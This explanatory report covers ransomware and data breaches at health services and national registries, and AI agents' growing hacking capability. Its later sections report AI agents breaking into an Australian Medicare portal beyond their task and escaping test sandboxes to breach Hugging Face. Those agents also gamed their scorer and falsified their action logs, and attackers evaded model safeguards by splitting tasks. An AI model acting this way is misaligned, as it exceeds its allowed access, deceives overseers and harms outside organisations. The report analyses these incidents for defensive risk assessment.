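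A patient's test results, scans, prescriptions, radiotherapy plans and appointments usually sit in separate systems, whereas a land register keeps one authoritative entry for each plot. A surgeon may need several of these systems for one operation. Ireland's health service had more than 1,000 software applications when criminals attacked it in 2021.

National health registers hold one kind of information about a whole population, such as the vaccine doses each person has had. A cancer register records diagnoses and outcomes, mainly for research and planning, so doctors can treat patients for weeks without it. Hospital records contain the details of care, such as the drug dose a nurse gave an hour ago, and staff notice their loss at once.

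A patient index gives each person a number and links that number to their files. The index holds few medical facts, but without it staff may open the wrong person's file or create a second file for someone who already has one.

Missing information can be as dangerous as false information. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks on health services in 13 countries. In one study, the ward was unlikely to discover an allergy that staff had missed when they admitted the patient. Elsewhere, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and surgeons without scans risked operating on the wrong part of the spine.

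### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened a malicious Excel file from a phishing email. The intruder launched the Conti ransomware on 14 May, after 57 days in the HSE's network. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, found that the intruder used well-known techniques and that staff missed several chances to stop the attack.

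The first chance to stop the attack came on 31 March, when antivirus software detected two common attack tools on the employee's computer. The software was in monitoring mode, so it raised an alert but didn't block them. The intruder then did little until 7 May, when they reached the HSE's servers. Over the next five days they broke into the systems of seven hospitals, which was easier because the national network was as open internally as the one at Romania's land registry.

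On 10 May one hospital asked its security supplier about an alert. The supplier thought the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, and the hospital did not investigate further. On 12 May another hospital warned the HSE of suspicious activity coming from the HSE's network. The HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The ransomware ran at about 01:00 on 14 May.

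The hospital that had warned the HSE called in specialists and escaped encryption. Most of the Department of Health's systems also escaped it. PwC thought the HSE could probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as the hospital did. The HSE had only about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, including two students, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise their jobs required.

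The HSE's management estimated that 80% of its IT environment was encrypted. Investigators found signs of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, which PwC regards as a minimum because staff had already rebuilt some machines. The HSE managed more than 4,500 servers and 70,000 other devices, so 80% is possible for the servers but unlikely for the devices. Users lost access to all systems, encrypted or not, because the HSE switched everything off to stop the ransomware from spreading.

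Thirty-one of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. Five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment, and some patients halfway through a course needed new scans because staff could not access their treatment plans. Staff gave patients temporary record numbers, which the HSE later had to match with the patients' existing files. Without email, hospitals were also slow to report births to the civil register, so some parents waited longer for child benefit or a passport.

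The ransomware did not reach the national vaccination system, which ran in the cloud and was offline for only a few hours. PwC counted this among the things that kept the attack from being worse. The national system for sharing X-rays and other scans went down with the other systems.

### What the decryption key saved

The HSE first tried to restore its systems from backups. The ransomware had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE had copied backups to offline tape only periodically. Two years earlier, internal auditors had found that the HSE had no standard approach to backup across its data centres, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General.

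On 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key, although the HSE had not paid the ransom of almost $20 million. The attackers in Indonesia did the same three years later. PwC concluded that without the key the HSE would very probably have lost a significant amount of data permanently. It could not estimate how much data, or how long recovery from backups would have taken, but expected that it would have taken considerably longer than recovery with the key.

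Even with the key, recovery took more than four months. Technicians had to load the decryption software onto each machine, then clean and check it before reconnecting it.

| Date in 2021 | Days after the attack | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 31 | 47% | 51% |
| 20 July | 67 | 94% | 86% |
| 17 August | 95 | 100% | 95% |
| 21 September | 130 | 100% | 99% |

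Some of this delay was avoidable. The HSE had no complete list of its applications, their owners or the servers they ran on, so staff had to compile one during the crisis. It also had no agreed order for restoring most of the applications. Teams began with seven priority applications, then changed their approach when they realised that a clinic needs many connected systems to operate.

PwC wrote that the decryption key had made it possible to recover all the data, but the HSE later told the state auditor that some data was irretrievable. The two statements may concern different data. Staff working on paper had no automatic prompts to complete a form, so they may never have recorded some patient information. At least one server, which collected antivirus alerts, also could not be recovered.

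The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, about a quarter of its IT budget for that year. The figure excludes costs to the independent hospitals the HSE funds, and the time HSE staff spent on paper records and on typing them up afterwards. The Comptroller and Auditor General noted that nobody had worked out the full cost. The HSE's early estimate for improving its security, €657 million over seven years, is separate from the cost of the attack.

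### Costa Rica's national health record, 2022

Costa Rica's social security fund, the CCSS, runs the country's public hospitals and clinics. Its digital health record, EDUS, keeps each person's medical and social security information in a single file, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Expediente Digital Único en Salud (EDUS) de Costa Rica*. EDUS is therefore both a national register and the record doctors use during a consultation. Patients do not have to repeat their history at every clinic, but one outage can affect the whole country.

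Early on 31 May 2022, staff at a hospital in Heredia noticed patient files that appeared empty, according to The Tico Times' *Hacking of Costa Rican Social Security Fund Affects Hospital* (2022). The Costa Rican Social Security Fund then switched off EDUS, its digital health record system, and its other systems as a precaution. The shutdown disrupted care but also kept doctors from relying on files that wrongly looked empty.

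The fund's president said that day that the attack had hit 30 of its 1,500 servers and that there was no evidence of damage to a critical database. Rappler reported that the shutdown affected some 1,200 hospitals and clinics and that the fund expected it to last several days. It lasted far longer. After almost three months, 130 of 147 health centres could use EDUS again, according to QCostarica's *CCSS enables EDUS in health centers after almost three months*. (The lower total probably counts groups of small clinics as one centre.)

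The outage delayed operations, appointments and laboratory results, according to a Costa Rican presentation published by the Council of Europe. It does not give the number of appointments lost. Three days after the attack, the country's ombudsman asked the fund how it would reschedule them and whether it had a contingency plan (Defensoría de los Habitantes, *Defensoría preocupada por afectación en servicios de salud*, 2022). A hospital cannot easily call the people whose visits it has missed if its appointment list is offline. In 2021, one Irish hospital learned of its appointments only when patients arrived with their letters.

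### Attacks in 2026

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) lost the use of computer systems again in June 2026, this time because of an attack on a supplier that stores data. Staff could not use email or the internet (Maguire, 2026, *HSE computer systems down after cyber attack on third party*). Better defences inside the HSE would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

On 27 November 2026, Israel's health ministry received indications of a cyberattack, and the country's health funds blocked connections from abroad, ynet reported. This precaution is milder than Ireland's in 2021 because doctors inside the country can keep working, but it does not stop an intruder who is already in the network or who connects through a computer in Israel.

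Neither of the 2026 reports describes damage to a national health register, but both are early news reports and later findings could change this. Accounts of the attacks in Ireland in 2021 and Costa Rica in 2022 do not describe the permanent loss of a national health register either, although Ireland may have needed the attackers' decryption key to avoid one.

### Evidence of harm to patients

The number of patients harmed by the 2021 attack in Ireland is unknown, because many records from those weeks were on paper and the pandemic was disrupting care at the same time. The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital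 rose by 34–38%.

The rise is relative, so if 30 in 1,000 such patients would normally die in hospital (an invented figure), an attack would raise the number to about 40 or 41. The researchers estimated that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the whole period, about one a month.

Patients who were already in hospital when an attack began are worth studying for two reasons. First, they were admitted before anyone knew of the attack. A hospital under attack often sends ambulances elsewhere, so its new patients may be more or less ill than usual, and a change in deaths among them would be hard to interpret. Second, patients already in hospital cannot easily move to another one when the computers fail.

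Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. Attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural than others, so comparing them with all hospitals could confuse the effect of the attack with the effect of size. *Hacked to Pieces*, an earlier version of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, mainly used other hospitals in the same state for comparison and also found more deaths, so the result does not seem to depend on the choice of comparison.

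The study is limited as evidence about national registers because it covers one country, mostly older patients and attacks on individual hospitals or chains. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere. The failure of a national record could do more harm because nearby hospitals would lose access to it too. It could do less harm if each hospital's own laboratory and pharmacy systems kept working.

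*What Happens to Rural Hospitals During a Ransomware Attack* found that rural hospitals lost 14.7% of their admissions in the first week of an attack, compared with 16.9% at urban hospitals. But the nearest hospital still working was four to seven times as far from the rural hospitals as from the urban ones, in both distance and travel time.

The evidence on neighbouring hospitals conflicts. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at these hospitals. Straw and colleagues summarise a study of one attack, which found that the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at nearby hospitals. Few people have a cardiac arrest near any one hospital in a few weeks, so the size of that fall is very uncertain. Both findings could be right, because a crowded emergency department may be deadly for the few patients who cannot wait but have little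 effect on the overall death rate.

British evidence is weaker. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* that infected National Health Service hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions a day when the ransomware spread in 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links WannaCry to a mortality index about 7 points higher at affected hospitals that year (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). The attack probably did not cause a difference that large, because the worst disruption lasted about a week and the index covers the whole year. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised their death rates.

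Comparing whole years can also miss real harm, because a few bad weeks would barely change a yearly average. One study in Straw and colleagues' review compared deaths and lengths of stay in years with and without an attack and found no difference.

The review shows what can go wrong, including delayed blood tests, interrupted radiotherapy and fetal monitors that staff could not rely on. It cannot show how often harm occurs, because 40 of its 59 studies are qualitative. Of the 316 harms it lists, 184 come from Reddit posts that nobody can check against medical records.

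Official counts probably miss many medical errors made during an attack, since staff normally report them through the computers that the attack has disabled. Some staff wrote on Reddit that they kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Hospitals could store paper incident forms with their other emergency supplies and collect the completed ones every day during an outage, which would help doctors spot dangerous errors in time to act.

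## What AI systems can do in a cyberattack

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to plan and carry out many steps with little or no human direction. In November 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended test network in all 12 attempts, without human help. Agents have also broken into real systems without permission, including an Australian government website for health statistics. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to destroy a registry.

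### Finding flaws

An intruder without a stolen password usually needs to exploit a flaw in the victim's software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill in AI models with 95 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time in spring 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

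The institute also ranks tasks by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

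The exact doubling rate is uncertain because AISI used only six long tasks and, for most of its tasks, had experts estimate the time instead of measuring it. But the test probably understates what the models can do, because AISI limited how much text they could process on each task. Without that limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure.

Finding flaws in real products is harder than finding them in targets prepared for a test. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, sets challenges on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol from July. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better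 on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the company's labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

Goryachev reports on a personal blog that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra found two previously undocumented flaws. Such flaws are valuable to attackers because no update fixes them yet. But attackers breached Romania's land registry through flaws that had been public for five years, so an agent that could exploit only known flaws would still have found flaws to exploit there.

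### Moving through a network and taking control

AISI tests whether AI agents can carry out a whole intrusion on their own by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

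AI agents make more progress when they use better models and when more money is spent on computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research paper on these two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power an agent used added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a limit.

Both ranges were easy in that the agent started inside the network and the designers had left a route for it to find. AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. It represents a company doing sensitive research and has separate zones for office work, administration and research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists further defences, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and protective software on the machines. The agent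 began without any account in the network and was told only its goal, which was to obtain the password hash of the research zone's chief administrator.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |

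GPT-5.6 Sol had recently achieved the best result on The Last Ones but failed on Zero Energy, which suggests that the new range is much harder. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months after Sol, solved Zero Energy in every run that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

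Besides trying known techniques, both successful models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating.

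The results are weaker evidence of how well agents can break into a network from outside. AISI mistakenly set up the network so that agents could make their connections appear internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was also switched off because it did not work well in the simulation, and this may have made passwords easier to steal. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and those that start inside it.

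AISI has also tested models on a real system, its own cloud platform. A misconfiguration there allowed an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by combining five steps. AISI reports that one model found this route for less than £150 in usage fees, and its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is good evidence of lateral movement because nobody had planted the weakness, although AISI had invited the models to look for one.

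### How a test network differs from a registry

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate an alarm, lock an account or disconnect a machine. AISI acknowledges that agents in its earlier ranges also lost nothing by setting off an alert. In such a network, an agent can set off alerts through many failed attempts and still succeed. At a registry with good monitoring, staff might shut the agent out after its first failures.

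Many registries do not have good monitoring. Staff at Romania's land registry took more than 86 hours to notice an intruder, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a fifth of that time. The Romanian network, which had almost no segmentation, was also worse defended than the test network.

A registry's network is larger and less orderly than the test network, Zero Energy, which has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old software. A land registry may have accounts for thousands of notaries and surveyors, and applications from several suppliers, installed over decades. This gives intruders more ways in, but also more to search before they find the systems they want to attack. The test covers some of that search, because the agents did not know Zero Energy's layout in advance.

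The test also ended when the agent had the administrator's password hash, so Zero Energy did not measure the skills an intruder would need next. An intruder who wants to destroy a registry still has to find and delete its backups, and one who wants to forge a title has to make a false entry look routine.

AISI tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies to public use, which make a model refuse or limit its help with hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI tightened these safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists, whom it monitors. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore get less help than the tested models could give. However, AISI did not measure what a skilled attacker could achieve with a model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve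 Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence that models can compromise a more secure network by themselves.

### Break-ins at real organisations

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to break in. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government body.

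Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released to parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "at this stage" nobody believed it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected.

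The agent was able to create a file on the server of a statistics portal, not a patient register, and this does not show that it could have changed anyone's record. The delay in discovering the breach is more worrying. OpenAI noticed it in August, while reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency seems not to have noticed the intrusion until then.

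The best-documented break-in by AI agents happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other, but they found a way around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack stage by stage.

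| Stage | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment | Exploited an unknown flaw in an internal software store to reach the internet |
| Entry | Used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online |
| Lateral movement | Exploited flaws in how the company processed uploaded data, and ran their own code on 41 of its production systems |
| Administrator rights | Gained the equivalent of an administrator's control over one group of servers |
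| Theft | Read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of source code |
| Destruction | None reported |

The attack was unusually large. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July. At OpenAI's offices, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

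The agents were trying to pass their test. Some had been set impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for ways to trick the scoring program instead, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their tasks. METR's account has limits because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR knew of no important omission that the account did not mention.

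OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning its research network, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and reports that the company also used AI to detect and analyse it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public. An active defender can evidently notice such an attack, although here the agents had already taken source code.

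They also practised falsifying the record of their actions, which they believed the scoring program would read. They worked out how to make it show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Anyone investigating a similar attack on a registry would need logs that the intruder could not reach.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings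 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they did.

The models in these cases had at least some reason to think they were only taking a test. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, deliberately aimed agents at a real company, Anthropic. They said the agents entered its business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no source code, model weights or conversations.

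Cathedral, which had a product to promote, and Anthropic, which had a reputation to protect, dispute how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules for such research. Even Anthropic's account is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the target was a working company with unusually strong reasons to invest in security.

### Criminal and state use

Criminals were using agents a year before these incidents. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, describes a criminal who used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped to break into networks, chose which data to take and drafted the ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting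 it.

In November 2025, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed a spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was working for a security company. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had found, so the hackers had to check its results.

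Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The company could see the attackers' instructions to the model, which outside investigators rarely can, but its estimate of the AI's share of the work is hard to check. The cases are also old for this field, and models from 2025 could not finish The Last Ones.

By July 2026, attackers had used AI for destruction as well as theft, in a model-driven extortion campaign that CERT-EU reported. A similar campaign could seriously damage a registry if the intruder could reach its backups.

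Some malware uses a language model while it runs. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team, described a program called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence hacking group. LameHug sent a written description of each task to a language model on the internet and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents.

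The model added little here, because the tasks were simple and the programmers could have written the commands into the malware themselves. Leaving them out may make the program harder for antivirus software to recognise, because the suspicious part is missing from the file. But the malware then stops working if the victim's network blocks the connection to the model or the provider closes the account. In November 2025, Google's investigators described a second program, PromptFlux, which used Google's own model to rewrite its code so that it could avoid detection. They thought it was still under development and found that it could not yet compromise a victim's network.

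Fast, automated attacks are not new. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attacks have spread automatically since the Morris worm of 1988, and that the defences which stop even the fastest of them do not need AI. He thinks much of the alarm about AI attacks is marketing. However, a worm such as WannaCry repeats the steps its author programmed and fails where they don't work. The agents on Zero Energy had no planted route to follow and worked out their own, which used to require a skilled person for every victim.

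The developers of the strongest models can ban customers who misuse them, but they cannot ban users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, including to remove safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, suggests that the gap has stayed about the same. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi for download in November. It matched Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three ranges with stronger defences than the early ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra during the first half of 2027.

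### Whether AI has destroyed a registry

The published accounts of the attacks on registries in Ukraine, Slovakia and Romania do not mention AI. This is only moderate evidence that the attackers did not use it, because the public record of all three attacks has large gaps. However, the attacks in Ukraine and Slovakia happened before there were models that could complete an attack on a whole test network.

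The lack of a known case is weak evidence of what agents could do now. Deleting servers takes much less skill than getting the rights to do so. At Hugging Face, agents had an administrator's control over a group of production servers and could probably have erased data there, but erasing it would not have helped them pass their test.

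## How automation changes the risk to registries

Breaking into a registry has so far required skilled people, who are scarce. AI agents can now do much of their work for a few hundred dollars, and many registries run software with known flaws that nobody has fixed. Attackers therefore seem likely to break into more registries, finish faster and sometimes hit many at once. Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others, and more attacks would not necessarily destroy more registers.

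### Whether a shortage of skill holds attackers back

In 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how AI would change cyberattacks. It sorted attackers into highly capable states, a middle group that included organised criminals, and novices such as activists and opportunistic criminals. It expected AI to help novices most, for example in tricking people out of their passwords. That forecast makes sense only if a lack of skill had been holding novices back.

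The attack on Romania's land registry suggests that labour is not the main limit on attacks against registries. It took four days and may have been the work of one person. Someone who spent four working days on each registry could attack about 60 a year. Preparation and failed attempts would lower that number, but a few dozen such people could still have attacked every national land registry in the world. Yet the clearest cases since late 2024 number only three, in Ukraine, Slovakia and Romania. Most people with the necessary skill evidently preferred other targets or did not want to attack anyone.

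There is better evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper. In the British government's tests, an agent took over a defended network at a median cost of $168. If attacking a real registry cost ten times as much, $100,000 would still pay for about 60 attempts.

Registries have had old flaws, but most of the evidence comes from victims, and registries that update promptly seldom make the news. A Dutch survey avoids this bias. In October 2026 the broadcaster BNR checked more than 900 municipal websites two days after an emergency update and found that more than 50 were possibly still vulnerable (Hartholt, 2026, *Tientallen gemeentelijke websites nog kwetsbaar na groot PHP-lek*), so most councils had acted quickly. However, an extortionist can test all 900 automatically and attack those that are slow to update.

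The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in June 2026 that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more software flaws, although software makers were finding and fixing far more of them.

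Five months without a visible rise is weak evidence against a forecast measured in months, especially since many intrusions are discovered late. The NCSC also has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants organisations to spend more on security. It thinks AI-powered malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*), a longer forecast that is easier to check.

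### A simple model of permanent losses

The number of registers lost for good depends on four quantities:

permanent losses a year = registries × serious attempts on each × chance of reaching the core × chance that no copy survives

In a serious attempt, a person or an AI agent works at getting into a particular registry. The core is the central database and the management plane that controls it. Suppose there are 200 registries, each faces one serious attempt every two years, 5% of attempts reach the core, and in 20% of those cases no copy of the register survives. The world then loses 200 × 0.5 × 5% × 20% = 1 register a year. These figures are invented, because nobody has published reliable counts of failed attempts.

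| Case | Attempts per registry a year | Chance of reaching the core | Outages a year | Chance that a copy survives | Permanent losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 5% | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Ten times the attempts | 5 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Ten times the attempts, better copies | 5 | 5% | 50 | 98% | 1 |
| Ten times the attempts, better defences | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | 80% | 1 |

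Better backup copies can keep permanent losses from rising even if attempted attacks increase tenfold, but they don't prevent outages, which would still rise from 5 to 50 a year. With 200 registries, the average registry would go down once every four years instead of once every forty. If each outage lasted four weeks, as in Romania, notaries and banks would face serious disruption even if no register were permanently lost.

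In this model, AI raises only the number of attempts, but it could also make each attempt more likely to succeed. If the chance of reaching the core also rose from 5% to 10%, there would be 100 outages a year and, with the original backups, 20 permanent losses.

The last two quantities are also connected, since one stolen administrator's password may give access to both the core and the backups. The model also leaves out theft and silent alteration, so a registry badly harmed by either could still count as a success.

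### Attacks that finish before anyone looks

If a registry's IT staff leave at 18:00 on Friday and return at 08:00 on Monday, an intruder has 62 hours without them. The 86-hour intrusion in Romania lasted longer than that, so the staff had one full working day to notice something. The best model's median run in the British test took about 15 hours. An attack of that length, starting when the staff left on Friday, would be over by about 09:00 on Saturday.

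A real attack would probably take longer, since the intruder also has to find the backups. But a registry that relies on people to read its alerts would need someone on duty all weekend, with the authority to disconnect a server. Software can react faster by automatically locking an account or isolating a machine, but it has to be set to do so. Ireland's health service had set its antivirus software only to raise alerts.

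### Denmark's population register, September 2026

An intruder made millions of searches in Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) in ten days, and the authorities noticed only after the searches had stopped. The register covers about 11 million people, including the dead and those who have moved abroad. It records church membership and any limits on a person's legal capacity, according to Inside IT's *Hackerangriff auf Dänemarks Personenregister* (2026).

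According to CPR (2026), the intruder searched the register by misusing a Danish company's lawful access, and so did not need to break into the register itself. Private firms can look up their customers' addresses, and B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026) reports that 1,039 companies, including banks, insurers and law firms, have access. The intruder obtained names, addresses and personal numbers for about 8.8 million people.

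Denmark's data protection agency described a very large number of automated searches aimed at finding valid personal numbers (Martin, 2026, *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*). A company's account made about 14 million searches, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). Over ten days, that is about 16 a second. A clerk making one search every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 20 working years to make that many.

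The program may have started from a list of personal numbers, or used the rules by which Denmark assigns them, rather than guessing at random. A Danish personal number has ten digits, and the first six give the date of birth. There are about 365 million possible numbers for 11 million people, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. If the count of 14 million includes failed searches, the intruder succeeded about 63% of the time. An ordinary script would have been enough for either method, and the Danish accounts do not mention AI.

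The misuse seems to have run from 10 to 20 September, but the access stayed open until 2 October. An unusually large bill for the searches exposed the misuse, according to B.T.'s *CPR-læk blev opdaget på grund af dyr faktura* (2026). B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Christina Egelund, admitted that the safeguards around such access had been too weak and said that an employee of the register had spotted the unusual activity. The employee may have been looking at the bill, so the two explanations are compatible.

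After the breach, the ministry reminded all 1,039 companies that they must have a person responsible for security and keep checking which employees can use the register. That is sensible, but a limit on searches would have helped more. The register's office noted that the searches far exceeded the company's number of customers. If the company had 100,000 customers (an invented figure) and the register blocked any account after twice that many searches, an intruder making 16 searches a second would have been blocked after about three and a half hours, with at most 200,000 people's data taken.

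The breach was a theft of data, and there is no report of altered or deleted entries. The company's access only allowed searches, so the same program could not have destroyed the register. But some outside users, such as notaries, can file changes to a land register. An attacker with a stolen account of that kind could submit false applications as quickly as this program made searches, unless a registrar has to approve each one.

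### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers released emergency updates for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run their own code on a web server.

One of the PHP flaws was recorded in a 2024 security audit. Work on it stalled because the developers could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. AI tools changed this, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Researchers used services from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP, and on 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported that the flaws were exploitable. OpenAI and two other security companies also found them.

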